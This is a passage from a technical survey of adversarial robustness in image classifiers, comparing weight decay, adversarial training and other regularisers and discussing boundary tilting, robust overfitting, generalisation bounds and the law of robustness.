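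Once the examples are safely classified, adversarial training mostly stops shrinking the weights, but $L_1$ weight decay continues. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this in favour of adversarial training, arguing that weight decay overestimates what an attacker can do, especially in deep networks. This fits their MNIST results, where adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25 but an $L_1$ coefficient a hundred times smaller was already too strong.

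Galloway, Tanay and Taylor disagreed. The penalty fades only if the model can classify the attacked examples correctly and confidently, which requires a small attack size, ε. With a large ε, many examples stay on the steep part of the loss and the penalty persists. They compared the two methods on telling handwritten 3s from 7s, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack that moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM is the strongest attack of its size against a linear model, so these error rates are the exact worst case at ε = 0.25.

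| Training | Error on normal digits | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow's baseline | 1.6% | 99% |
| $L_2$ weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 64% |
| $L_2$ weight decay, λ = 0.05, starting from the average 3 minus the average 7 | 4% | 59% |
| $L_1$ weight decay, λ = 3.25 | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training | about 4% | about 29% |

Adversarial training did better in this comparison, and with only two classes an error of 59% is worse than guessing. However, the adversarially trained model relied on a few heavily weighted pixels, so an attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels to white. The $L_2$ model that started from the average digits held up reasonably well against both attacks. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor concluded that weight decay was the sounder tool. It seems safer to conclude only that weight decay protected against more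 kinds of attack, but less well than adversarial training did against the attack used in training.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin explain how a linear model can become fragile without losing accuracy. They start from the nearest centroid classifier, which labels an input by whichever class average is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages and at right angles to the line joining them. The deviation angle of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that line. If the boundary still passes through the midpoint, the distance from each class average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle, so the boundary gets very close to the data as the angle approaches 90 degrees.

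Tilting the boundary along a direction in which the data hardly varies changes few labels. In one calculation, the variance along that direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the labels, but it can reduce the distance between the class averages and the boundary to about a sixth of its original value.

Fitting awkward examples can tilt a classifier's boundary. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 by 100 images whose left halves were noise and whose right halves were all black or all white. A support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes, learned to ignore the noise and had no adversarial examples. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. A classifier can only guess the labels of these images, so the lowest achievable error was 2.5%. With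 regularisation, the SVM misclassified 2.2% of the training images, so it had overfitted only slightly, and its deviation angle was 3 degrees. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image and the angle was 87 degrees. The changes needed to fool it were barely visible and looked like static, as they do for deep networks.

In SVMs trained on 3s and 7s at seven strengths of regularisation, the deviation angle was about 4 degrees at the strongest setting and 83 degrees at the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so some of the tilt up to that point improved accuracy. As regularisation weakened further, training error fell towards zero, but test error rose and the boundary kept tilting. This is probably the cleanest evidence that weak regularisation causes fragility, since the data stayed the same throughout.

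Tilting differs from the frozen random weights in two-layer ReLU networks, which require directions in which the examples do not vary at all. Tilting needs at least a little variation, because a direction in which all examples are identical cannot help to separate them. In these SVMs, the weights never tilted into directions with no variation.

Tanay and Griffin also rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, a common preprocessing step, and tuned the regularisation for accuracy. The error was only 1.2%, but the deviation angle in the original pixel space was about 86 degrees. The rescaling had magnified pixels that hardly vary, so a modest weight on a rescaled pixel was equivalent to a very large weight on the original one. Weight decay therefore helps only if small weights correspond to small responses in the space where the attacker works. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network,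 because its later layers operate on representations. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks suffer from a curved version of tilting, but said that nobody yet knew how to regularise them effectively.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) proposes that adversarial training removes the tilt. In its experiments, networks trained against stronger attacks had adversarial examples closer to the data manifold, as one would expect if their boundaries no longer tilted toward it. The proposal is still a conjecture, because nobody can measure the tilt of a deep network's boundary as directly as the angle of an SVM's.

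### What each regulariser constrains

The main regularisers for deep networks act on different things and in different places.

| Method | What it does | Where it constrains the network |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Penalises large weights | Everywhere, but indirectly |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training, so units cannot depend on particular partners | At the training inputs |
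| Input-gradient penalty | Penalises the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels | At the training inputs, in all directions |
| Jacobian penalty | Penalises the slopes of all the outputs with respect to the pixels | At the training inputs, in all directions |
| Lipschitz bound | Limits how steep each layer can be | Everywhere |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of two images with blended labels | On the lines between training images |

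Mixup is poorly suited to the problem of empty directions, because if all training images lie in a subspace, every blend of them lies there too. An input-gradient penalty does reach the empty directions, because the gradient includes the slope along them. It is closely related to adversarial training, since for small ε, the worst change of $L_2$ length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the gradient. The penalty controls this estimate but not how the network behaves further from the training images, where the gradient may be different.

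A Lipschitz bound $K$ limits how much a network's score can change per unit of input change. If a two-class network's score is $s$, the bound guarantees that no input change smaller than $|s|/K$ can flip the label. The linear formula is a special case, with $K = \|w\|_1$ for changes measured in the $L_\infty$ norm. But a small $K$ does not by itself make a network robust. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor point out that dividing a network's outputs by ten divides $K$ by ten without changing any label.

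The same goes for weight decay, which affects the decision boundary only through training. In a four-layer ReLU network without bias terms, halving every weight divides the output by 16 but changes no predictions. During training, smaller outputs keep the loss from flattening out, so correctly classified examples continue to influence where the boundary goes.

### Weak attacks and stronger ones

Early tests of these methods often used attacks that were too easy. Parseval networks, proposed in 2017, keep the Lipschitz constant of various layers at or below 1. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor note that the evaluation relied on single-step attacks, which assume that the loss is close to linear. A network can resist these attacks if its loss becomes more curved, even if its decision boundary is no farther from the data. They describe the gains beyond adversarial training as modest, even against these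 attacks. They also list deep contractive networks, which penalised the slope of the representation near training inputs, among the defences that stronger attacks defeated.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, pretraining and averaging several models gave no significant protection even against FGSM, an easy one-step attack. Training on random noise did no better. Under FGSM, their MNIST network had an error of 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random shifts of 0.25 in every pixel, and 90.4% after training with random shifts of up to 0.25. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, but the network was tested against the same attack it had trained on.

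Weight decay does affect the robustness of small deep networks. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) reports an experiment with LeNet, an early convolutional network, trained once with a decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. It took larger changes to make the more regularised version misclassify an image, and those changes looked more meaningful to people. The comparison shows ten images, and the paper describes high weight decay as "clearly not the panacea".

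Galloway, Tanay and Taylor adversarially trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then attacked both versions with 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). For perturbation budgets below 16/255, where 255 is the full range of a pixel, weight decay usually added 3 to 6 percentage points of robust accuracy over adversarial training alone. Above that budget, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

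Galloway and colleagues argued for shrinking the unexplored space through strong regularisation. Their best-known result also can't show that regularisation replaces adversarial training, because their three-layer network combined weight decay with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it had a standard accuracy of 56% and kept 72% of that, or about 40% robust accuracy, under 50 steps of PGD at 8/255. This was good for its size, though the much larger network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% under the same attack, with a standard accuracy nearly 32 points higher. When Galloway and colleagues retrained the larger network with 10 to 100 times its usual weight decay, its standard accuracy never rose above 30%.

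They also found that networks restricted in different ways fill the same gap in the training data differently. They trained networks to separate two concentric circles but removed two opposite quarters of the data. A network with ordinary weights drew a boundary that flattened out in the missing quarters, while one restricted to 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations correctly kept it round. On ImageNet, however, low precision barely helped. At a budget of 2/255, FGSM caused an error of 97.9% in a full-precision network and 96.8% in a 1-bit one, and the 1-bit network had a higher error on unmodified images (59.6% versus 38.8%).

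In adversarial training, weight decay can affect robust accuracy without changing accuracy on unmodified images (standard accuracy), so tuning it on standard accuracy alone can miss the most robust setting. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compares decays of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0005 in a large network. All three could reach the same standard accuracy, but 0.0005 gave the best robust accuracy, even when the runs with weaker decay lowered the learning rate early to avoid overfitting.

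### Is close fitting really the problem?

In *Robustness to adversarial examples can be improved with overfitting*, Deniz, Pedraza and colleagues (2020) take the opposite position to Tanay and Griffin. They argue that regularisation itself causes adversarial errors, because it stops the model from following the data closely in some places. In their experiments, models that fitted the training samples more closely were more robust.

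That is an association, and the noise-image experiment is a clear counterexample to any general rule that closer fitting helps. But the nearest-neighbour rule gives Deniz and colleagues some support, because it fits every training label exactly and was perfectly robust on the two parallel sheets discussed earlier under coverage. A linear model has to tilt its whole boundary to fit one odd example, while a more local model can fit the example and leave the rest of its boundary unchanged. So the harm from fitting closely depends on how a model does it and on whether the labels are right.

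There is a similar dispute over network size. Galloway and colleagues called spare capacity a liability. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, replicated earlier experiments, including those of Mądry and colleagues, and found that larger networks were more robust, though he doubted that size alone would ever be enough. A large network can go wrong in more ways between training examples, but it can also represent a boundary that stays away from all of them, which a small network may be unable to do. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of how well regularised a network is.

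### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks can usually train indefinitely without getting worse on new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this isn't true of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the training schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of each update) at epoch 100. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

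| Dataset | Norm and budget | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | $L_\infty$, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | $L_2$, 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% |

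The attack was PGD, with 10 steps in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, so a stronger attack would probably find more errors. The lowest error rates are also slightly understated, because Rice and colleagues selected them using the test set. Neither problem plausibly explains an 8-point rise on CIFAR-10, let alone the rises on ImageNet.

The overfitting began when the learning rate dropped, but gentler schedules did not prevent it. They smoothed the curves but made the best error worse. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the overfitting either. The experiments also tested $L_1$ and $L_2$ penalties, mixup, and cutout, which blanks out part of each training image. Some of these reduced the overfitting, but none did better than early stopping, which uses the version of the network saved when its robust error on held-out data was lowest. Adding a regulariser to early stopping usually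 brought no significant further gain.

Early stopping also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a method that balances standard error against robust error, had a published robust error of 43.4%, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement over plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues reproduced TRADES, its robust error was 44.1% at its best point in training and 50.6% at the end. Plain adversarial training reached 43.2% when stopped early. Much of the published advantage came from comparing a network stopped at its best point with one trained to the end.

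Early stopping is a form of regularisation, because it limits how far training can move the weights. It probably matched the other methods because they all keep the network from memorising the attacked versions of particular training images. None of them adds information about images the network has not seen. Rice and colleagues found one exception, semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled images. Its results varied widely during training, but at some points it beat early stopping. Synthetic images, which also add new examples, are another way to counter robust overfitting.

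Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that adapting how training uses each example reduced overfitting and improved robustness, both in fast adversarial training and when fine-tuning a pretrained network with additional data.

Catastrophic overfitting is a different problem from the slow memorisation that Rice and colleagues found. It affects fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack. The network stays robust to one-step attacks but suddenly loses its robustness to attacks with several steps. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trace it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM, the one-step attack, changes all pixels equally, even when most of them matter little. If the gradient is spread evenly over 100 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, their formula puts the FGSM change about 80 degrees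 away from the gradient. Their remedy measures this concentration and switches to a norm closer to $L_2$ when it is high, so that the attack follows the gradient more closely. This makes fast adversarial training more reliable, and it achieved competitive robustness on standard benchmarks without added noise or another penalty.

### The preference built into gradient descent

Many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent tends towards particular ones even without an added penalty. This tendency is known as implicit bias. For ReLU networks with the usual classification losses, very long training leads towards solutions that meet the mathematical conditions for having the smallest weights that still give every training example a margin of at least 1. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that in two-layer networks this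 can produce a fragile solution even when a robust one exists.

A simplified case with 100 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions, 50 from each of two classes, shows why. Each input has length 100 and is at right angles to all the others, so any two are about 141 apart. The two networks below both classify every input correctly with a margin of 1.

- The first has one hidden unit per example. Each unit computes $\max(0,\; 2x_i^\top x/10{,}000 - 1)$, which is 1 on its own example and 0 on all the others, and votes for that example's class. To flip a label, an attacker has to silence the right unit or wake one from the other class, and either takes a change of length at least 50.
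- The second adds up all the examples, with a minus sign for one class, and divides by 10,000 to get a single weight vector $w$ of length 0.1. Its score is $w^\top x$, which two hidden units can compute. A change of length 10 brings any training example to the boundary.

The first network is at least five times as robust as the second. But its squared weights add up to about 200, compared with 0.4 for the second, when we balance the weights between each network's two layers to make the total as small as possible. A preference for small weights, which was right for the blank border pixels, therefore favours the fragile network here, as would explicit weight decay. Adversarial training with a budget of 20 would rule out the second network without any new examples.

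The conditions in the proof exclude the first network altogether. They require each hidden unit to have

$$w_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i \sigma'_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad b_j = v_j\sum_i \lambda_i y_i \sigma'_{ij},$$

where $v_j$ is the unit's output weight, $\lambda_i$ is zero or positive, and $\sigma'_{ij}$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on example $i$ and 0 if it is not. Suppose a unit is active on one example only and votes for its class. Its weight vector is then $c\,x_i$ and its bias is the same positive number $c$. On any other example, the right angle makes the first part zero, but the bias still contributes $c$, so the unit is active there as well, which contradicts the assumption. Units in the trained network therefore have to share examples. The proof finds one direction, the sum of all the examples with their signs, that works against all the units together. Moving against it lowers the input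 to every unit that votes for the positive class and raises the input to every unit that votes for the negative class.

This argument holds only if the examples are few and nearly at right angles to each other. If every example has squared length $d$ and no two have a dot product larger than $p$, there must be fewer than $d/p$ examples. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition, since its 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions must overlap heavily. The theorem also covers only two-layer networks at the end of very long training. So it proves that gradient descent can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists, but not that this is why image classifiers are fragile.

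Networks can be fragile even when they are trained on many examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the argument to data that falls into clusters, where only the centres of different clusters need to be nearly at right angles. In the simplified case, if we replaced each of the 100 inputs with a tight cluster of 5 or 5,000 examples, the single weight vector would stay almost the same, and a change of length about 10 would still reach the boundary. The trained network classifies new inputs from these clusters correctly but remains fragile however many examples each cluster contains.

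## Why can a network generalise well and still be fragile?

A network generalises well if it is about as accurate on new inputs as on its training examples. A fragile network can still generalise well because generalisation concerns inputs drawn at random from the data distribution, whereas an attacker chooses inputs deliberately.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, start from a standard bound. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $n$ training examples, every network $f$ in a class satisfies

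$$R(f) \;\le\; R_n(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$R_n(f)$ is the average loss on the training examples, and $R(f)$ is the expected loss on a new one. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily the class fits random labels. The last term allows for an unlucky sample. It is about 0.02 for 50,000 examples and δ = 1%.

The bound limits how often the network is wrong, but not where its errors lie. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always positive. A classifier is wrong only on 50 intervals, each 0.0001 wide, with centres 0.02 apart. Its standard error is 0.5%. But every input is within 0.01 of an error, so an attacker who can shift inputs by that distance reduces robust accuracy to zero. Making the intervals ten times narrower cuts the standard error to 0.05% but leaves robust accuracy at zero.

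Errors off the data manifold can have zero probability under the data distribution. The four-unit network described earlier mislabels points above the plane that contains its data, and a test set drawn from that plane would not include those points. In high dimensions, even one small region of errors can lie close to most inputs, an effect called concentration of measure.

A robustness guarantee has to use the worst-case loss both in training and on new data. This is the highest loss an attacker can cause within its budget. The guarantee is useful only if some classifier achieves a low worst-case loss, and if a low worst-case loss on the training examples carries over to new ones.

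### The distance between classes

If an attacker could make a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four image datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. For each image, they measured the $L_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. An attacker with budget ε can move two images towards each other by ε each, so the distance has to exceed 2ε for the two to stay distinct.

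| Dataset | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

In all four datasets, the smallest distance between images with different labels is more than 2ε, though SVHN comes closest to failing this test. The SVHN training figure leaves out three of 73,257 images, because one image appeared twice with different labels and another was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases. The result depends on the attack budget, ε. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked MNIST with a budget of 0.5, which makes 2ε equal to 1.0, more than the smallest distance. That fits their observation that some attacked digits had begun to look like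 other digits.

Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated. If different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest possible member. A genuine image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so its own class is still the closest. Dividing the distances by $r$ gives scores with a Lipschitz constant of $1/r$, so the classifier is also smooth.

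An earlier theorem describes a setting in which accuracy and robustness conflict for any classifier. Yang and colleagues point out that the classes in that setting overlap and that the attacker can move an input at least as far as the distance between the class averages. Neither appears to be true of these datasets, so the theorem doesn't show that accuracy and robustness must conflict for image classifiers.

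The ideal classifier requires every image that could belong to each class. With a finite training set, the same method becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which can misclassify an image when no training image of the right class is near. The table gives distances to other classes only. A test image can be 0.22 from the nearest training image of a wrong class and further from any of its own class, so the separation does not show that 50,000 photographs are enough to find the classifier. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured samples, and that closer pairs may exist among images nobody has collected.

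Their training experiments show where existing methods fall short. The table gives CIFAR-10 results under 10 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. The last column averages, over the test images, the steepest change in the network's outputs that a search found within the budget around each image.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Local steepness |
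|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94% | 0% | 0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularisation | 81% | 25% | 21% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 84% | 93% | 44% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84% | 91% | 49% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 85% | 79% | 52% | 8 |

The ordinary network was not trained to be robust and is fragile even on its training images, so its fragility on new images is not a failure to generalise. The adversarially trained network is robust on 93% of its training images but on less than half that share of new ones. Generalisation theory describes this kind of gap, and extra examples should help most directly with it.

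Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, and recommend combining them with dropout. In their experiments, dropout raised robust accuracy on SVHN for every robust method they combined it with, but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-10 for plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues had reached about 57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same perturbation budget by stopping adversarial training early, though with a different network. Some of dropout's benefit may therefore come from limiting the robust overfitting that early stopping avoids.

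*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data. It uses networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, whose robustness can be certified instead of estimated by an attack.

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

To find the Rademacher complexity of a class, give each training example $z_i$ a random sign $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1, and look for the function $h$ in the class that matches the signs best:

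$$\mathfrak{R} = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\,\sup_h \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i\, h(z_i)\right].$$

If the class can match every possible set of signs, the bound on the error rises above 100% and is useless. Large networks can fit random labels, so useful bounds for them also need limits on the weights. The adversarial version replaces $h(z_i)$ with the worst value an attacker can cause within the budget.

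For a linear classifier, we already know that the attack lowers each margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The sum to be maximised is therefore

$$\sum_i \sigma_i y_i\, w^\top x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \sum_i \sigma_i.$$

The attack can never make the complexity smaller. Take any set of signs and the weights $w$ that match them best when there is no attack, then reverse all the signs and use $-w$. The first sum is the same in both cases, but the attack term changes sign, so it cancels when we average the two. The class therefore matches the signs at least as well on average as it did without an attack, and other weights may match them better still.

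The input dimension enters through $\|w\|_1$. If the Euclidean length of $w$ is at most $W$, its absolute weights can add up to as much as $W\sqrt d$, which happens when all $d$ weights have the same size. The random signs usually add up to something around $\sqrt n$ in size. When their sum is negative, the class gains by making $\|w\|_1$ as large as possible. After dividing by $n$, this adds a term of order

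$$\varepsilon W\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Yin and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant factor. If the model class limits $\|w\|_1$ directly, the factor of $\sqrt d$ disappears from the bounds. Consistent with this, they found on MNIST that an $L_1$ penalty could reduce the robust generalisation gap, the difference between robust performance on training data and on new data.

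The factor of $\sqrt d$ explains less about images than it may seem to, because the standard complexity of these classifiers also grows with $\sqrt d$. That complexity grows with the length of the inputs, and an image of $d$ pixels with typical values around 0.5 has a length of about $0.5\sqrt d$. At a budget of 8/255, the attack therefore adds less than a tenth to the complexity. Yin and colleagues set out to explain a far larger gap, in which an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of about 96% on its training images and 47% on test images.

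They also proved a lower bound on complexity containing $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$ for deep networks. The known upper bound without an attacker grows only logarithmically with the dimension $d$, but it covers a different class of networks because it also limits a further norm of every layer. Moreover, a large complexity means only that some network in the class may generalise badly, and training may not find that network.

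Yin and colleagues obtained an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer by replacing the true adversarial loss with a larger one that is easier to compute. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) correctly points out that bounding the complexity of a substitute loss does not bound the robust generalisation gap, although the substitute still gives a valid upper limit on the robust test error. The paper also notes that robust accuracy was about 80% on training data and 60% on test data, even after improvements to adversarial training.

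### When a vote beats any single classifier

Adversarial training looks for the network in a class with the lowest worst-case loss on the training data. A learning method is proper if it must return a member of the class, and improper if it may return something else, such as a vote among several members. In ordinary classification, a proper method can learn any class with a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination.

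*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that robust classification is harder than ordinary classification. Its proof constructs a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper method can learn robustly, however many examples it receives.

A simplified version of the construction has 300 possible inputs, all positive and far apart. Each classifier labels everything positive except 100 single points, each within an attacker's reach of a different input. No two classifiers are wrong at the same point. The data come only from the 200 inputs that have none of one particular classifier's errors nearby, so that classifier is perfectly robust on them.

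A learner who sees 100 examples cannot tell which set of inputs the data come from. Every classifier labels the examples correctly, and the learner can pick one with no errors near any of the examples. That classifier's 100 errors then lie near other inputs, and on average at least half of those inputs can still appear in the data. The expected robust error is therefore at least 25%. Larger versions of this construction cause the same problem for larger samples, and Montasser and colleagues combined all the sizes into a single class for which no sample is large enough.

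A majority vote among any three of these classifiers is correct everywhere, because at most one of them is wrong at any point. Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper method works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method trains classifiers robustly on small subsets of the data and adds them to a vote until the majority classifies every training example correctly under every possible attack. The number of examples it needs can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, though for linear classifiers it grows roughly with the square of that dimension.

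Poor robustness on new data does not prove that there was too little training data, because the learning rule may be the cause. But the class is artificial, and there is no proof that image networks resemble it. The vote works because no two classifiers share an error, whereas separately trained networks often make the same errors. This is probably why Goodfellow and colleagues got no significant protection from averaging several models.

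### Wrong labels

Xiong and colleagues list mislabelled examples among the properties of data that affect robustness. The problem is worst for a model that interpolates, meaning that it fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. Such a model is wrong at every mislabelled training input, so an attacker can cause an error starting from any correctly classified input that has a mislabelled one within the attack budget. Test accuracy may barely drop, because the region of error around each mislabelled input can be tiny.

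Adding data makes this worse if the share of wrong labels stays fixed. Let η be that share, and let $q$ be the probability that a random training input falls within the attacker's reach of a given test input. Each training example is then both within reach and mislabelled with probability $\eta q$. With $n$ examples, the chance that at least one is both is

$$1-(1-\eta q)^n \approx 1-e^{-\eta q n}.$$

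Suppose 1% of labels are wrong and $q$ is one in 10,000.

| Training examples | Test inputs within reach of a mislabelled example |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.9% |

Away from class boundaries, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong only when the nearest training example is mislabelled, so its standard error stays at about 1% in every row while its robust accuracy falls towards zero. Adding correctly labelled examples near a mislabelled one shrinks the region it affects, but removing that region requires a model that doesn't have to fit every label, such as a vote among many neighbours.

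The argument does not directly explain the fragility of CIFAR-10 networks, because $q$ is far too small. Yang and colleagues found that the smallest distance between a test image and a training image with a different label was 0.220, well above the usual budget of 0.031. This includes mislabelled training images, since their recorded labels differ from those of test images in their true class.

Wrong labels can still do harm further from the mislabelled examples if fitting them changes the model over a wide area. For example, fitting a few images of pure noise tilted the whole boundary of Tanay and Griffin's unregularised linear classifier.

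### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, worked out how steep a model of a given size must become to fit noisy labels. Their result relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including the uniform distribution on a sphere. It means that a smooth function is almost constant on nearly all inputs. For inputs in $d$ dimensions with lengths of about 1, and a function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$,

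$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\; 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)},$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the distribution. The simplest case has $n$ random inputs with random labels of +1 or −1. Ignoring constants, the argument has four steps.

1. To fit the data, $f$ must equal +1 on some inputs and −1 on others. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of these values, so a random input reaches that value with probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
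2. Around half of the $n$ inputs have to reach it. They are independent, so the chance that $f$ fits them all is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. If training can choose among $N$ functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most $N e^{-nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $\log N$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.
4. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size and precision can express a number of functions whose logarithm is about $p$, apart from logarithmic factors. So $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

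Rearranging gives the law:

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

With $n$ parameters, just enough to fit the labels, a network's Lipschitz constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it at a constant level takes about $nd$ parameters. If we collect ten times as many examples and fit them with the same network, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant rises by a factor of about 3.2, and keeping the bound where it was takes ten times as many parameters.

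The estimate of $nd$ parameters is close to the best possible, because a function with about that many can fit all the data without being steep. The function is a sum of smooth bumps, one on each training input, with a height equal to that input's label. Each bump takes $d$ numbers to store the input and one more for the label, so $n$ bumps take $n(d+1)$ parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, a comparison they called highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. This is roughly the right size, but the range is wide, and its lower end is five times the 200,000 parameters at which most of the robustness appeared.

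Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust models for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. Their estimate assumes that the data has an effective dimension in the thousands. The nearest-neighbour estimates described earlier were at most 43, and a dimension of 43 would give about 600 million parameters, which some of those networks already had. Bubeck and Sellke argue that nearest-neighbour estimates may not be appropriate here, because data on a lower-dimensional manifold can behave as if it had more dimensions. The ImageNet figure is not much of a prediction until researchers settle which dimension to use.

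Several other assumptions limit what we can infer from the law:

- The data must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of a limited number of groups that do.
- The parameters must not be astronomically large. Otherwise a single parameter could encode an enormous list of functions.
- The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, measured in Euclidean distance. A network could be steep somewhere that no attacker can reach from a natural image, and most experiments use $L_\infty$ budgets.
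- The law is only a lower limit. A network with enough parameters can still be fragile, as the results on implicit bias show for two-layer networks.

The assumption about isoperimetry matters most for the predicted model size. Without it, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, could prove only a lower limit of order $\sqrt{n/p}$ for arbitrary bounded data. This limit doesn't depend on the dimension $d$, so it no longer implies that a smooth fit needs $d$ times as many parameters as an ordinary one. More data still raises the limit for a model of fixed size.

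Wu and colleagues also proved that any function fitting the noisy labels, with any number of parameters, must have a maximum steepness of at least order $n^{1/d}$. The spacing between examples shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, as in the grid calculation earlier. A function that gives opposite labels to two neighbours has to change steeply between them, so halving the spacing doubles this lower limit. The denser coverage that makes clean data useful therefore forces a model that fits wrong labels to be steeper, and using a larger network does not avoid this.

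Recent work has mostly broadened the law. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for less tightly concentrated data, uneven mixtures of groups, models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another. The original theorem concerns squared error, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have extended it to common classification losses. That work also examines how the law relates to robust accuracy on new data, a question Bubeck and Sellke had left open.

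The law still applies only when the labels contain noise and the model's training error falls below the noise level. If the labels are clean, a small smooth function may fit them perfectly. If they are noisy, training can stop once the error reaches the noise level, and the law then sets no minimum size for a robust model. Bubeck and Sellke suggest early stopping for this reason and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues in support. Rice and colleagues did not measure label noise, so their experiments cannot confirm that this is why early stopping works.

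## How many more labelled examples does a robust classifier need?

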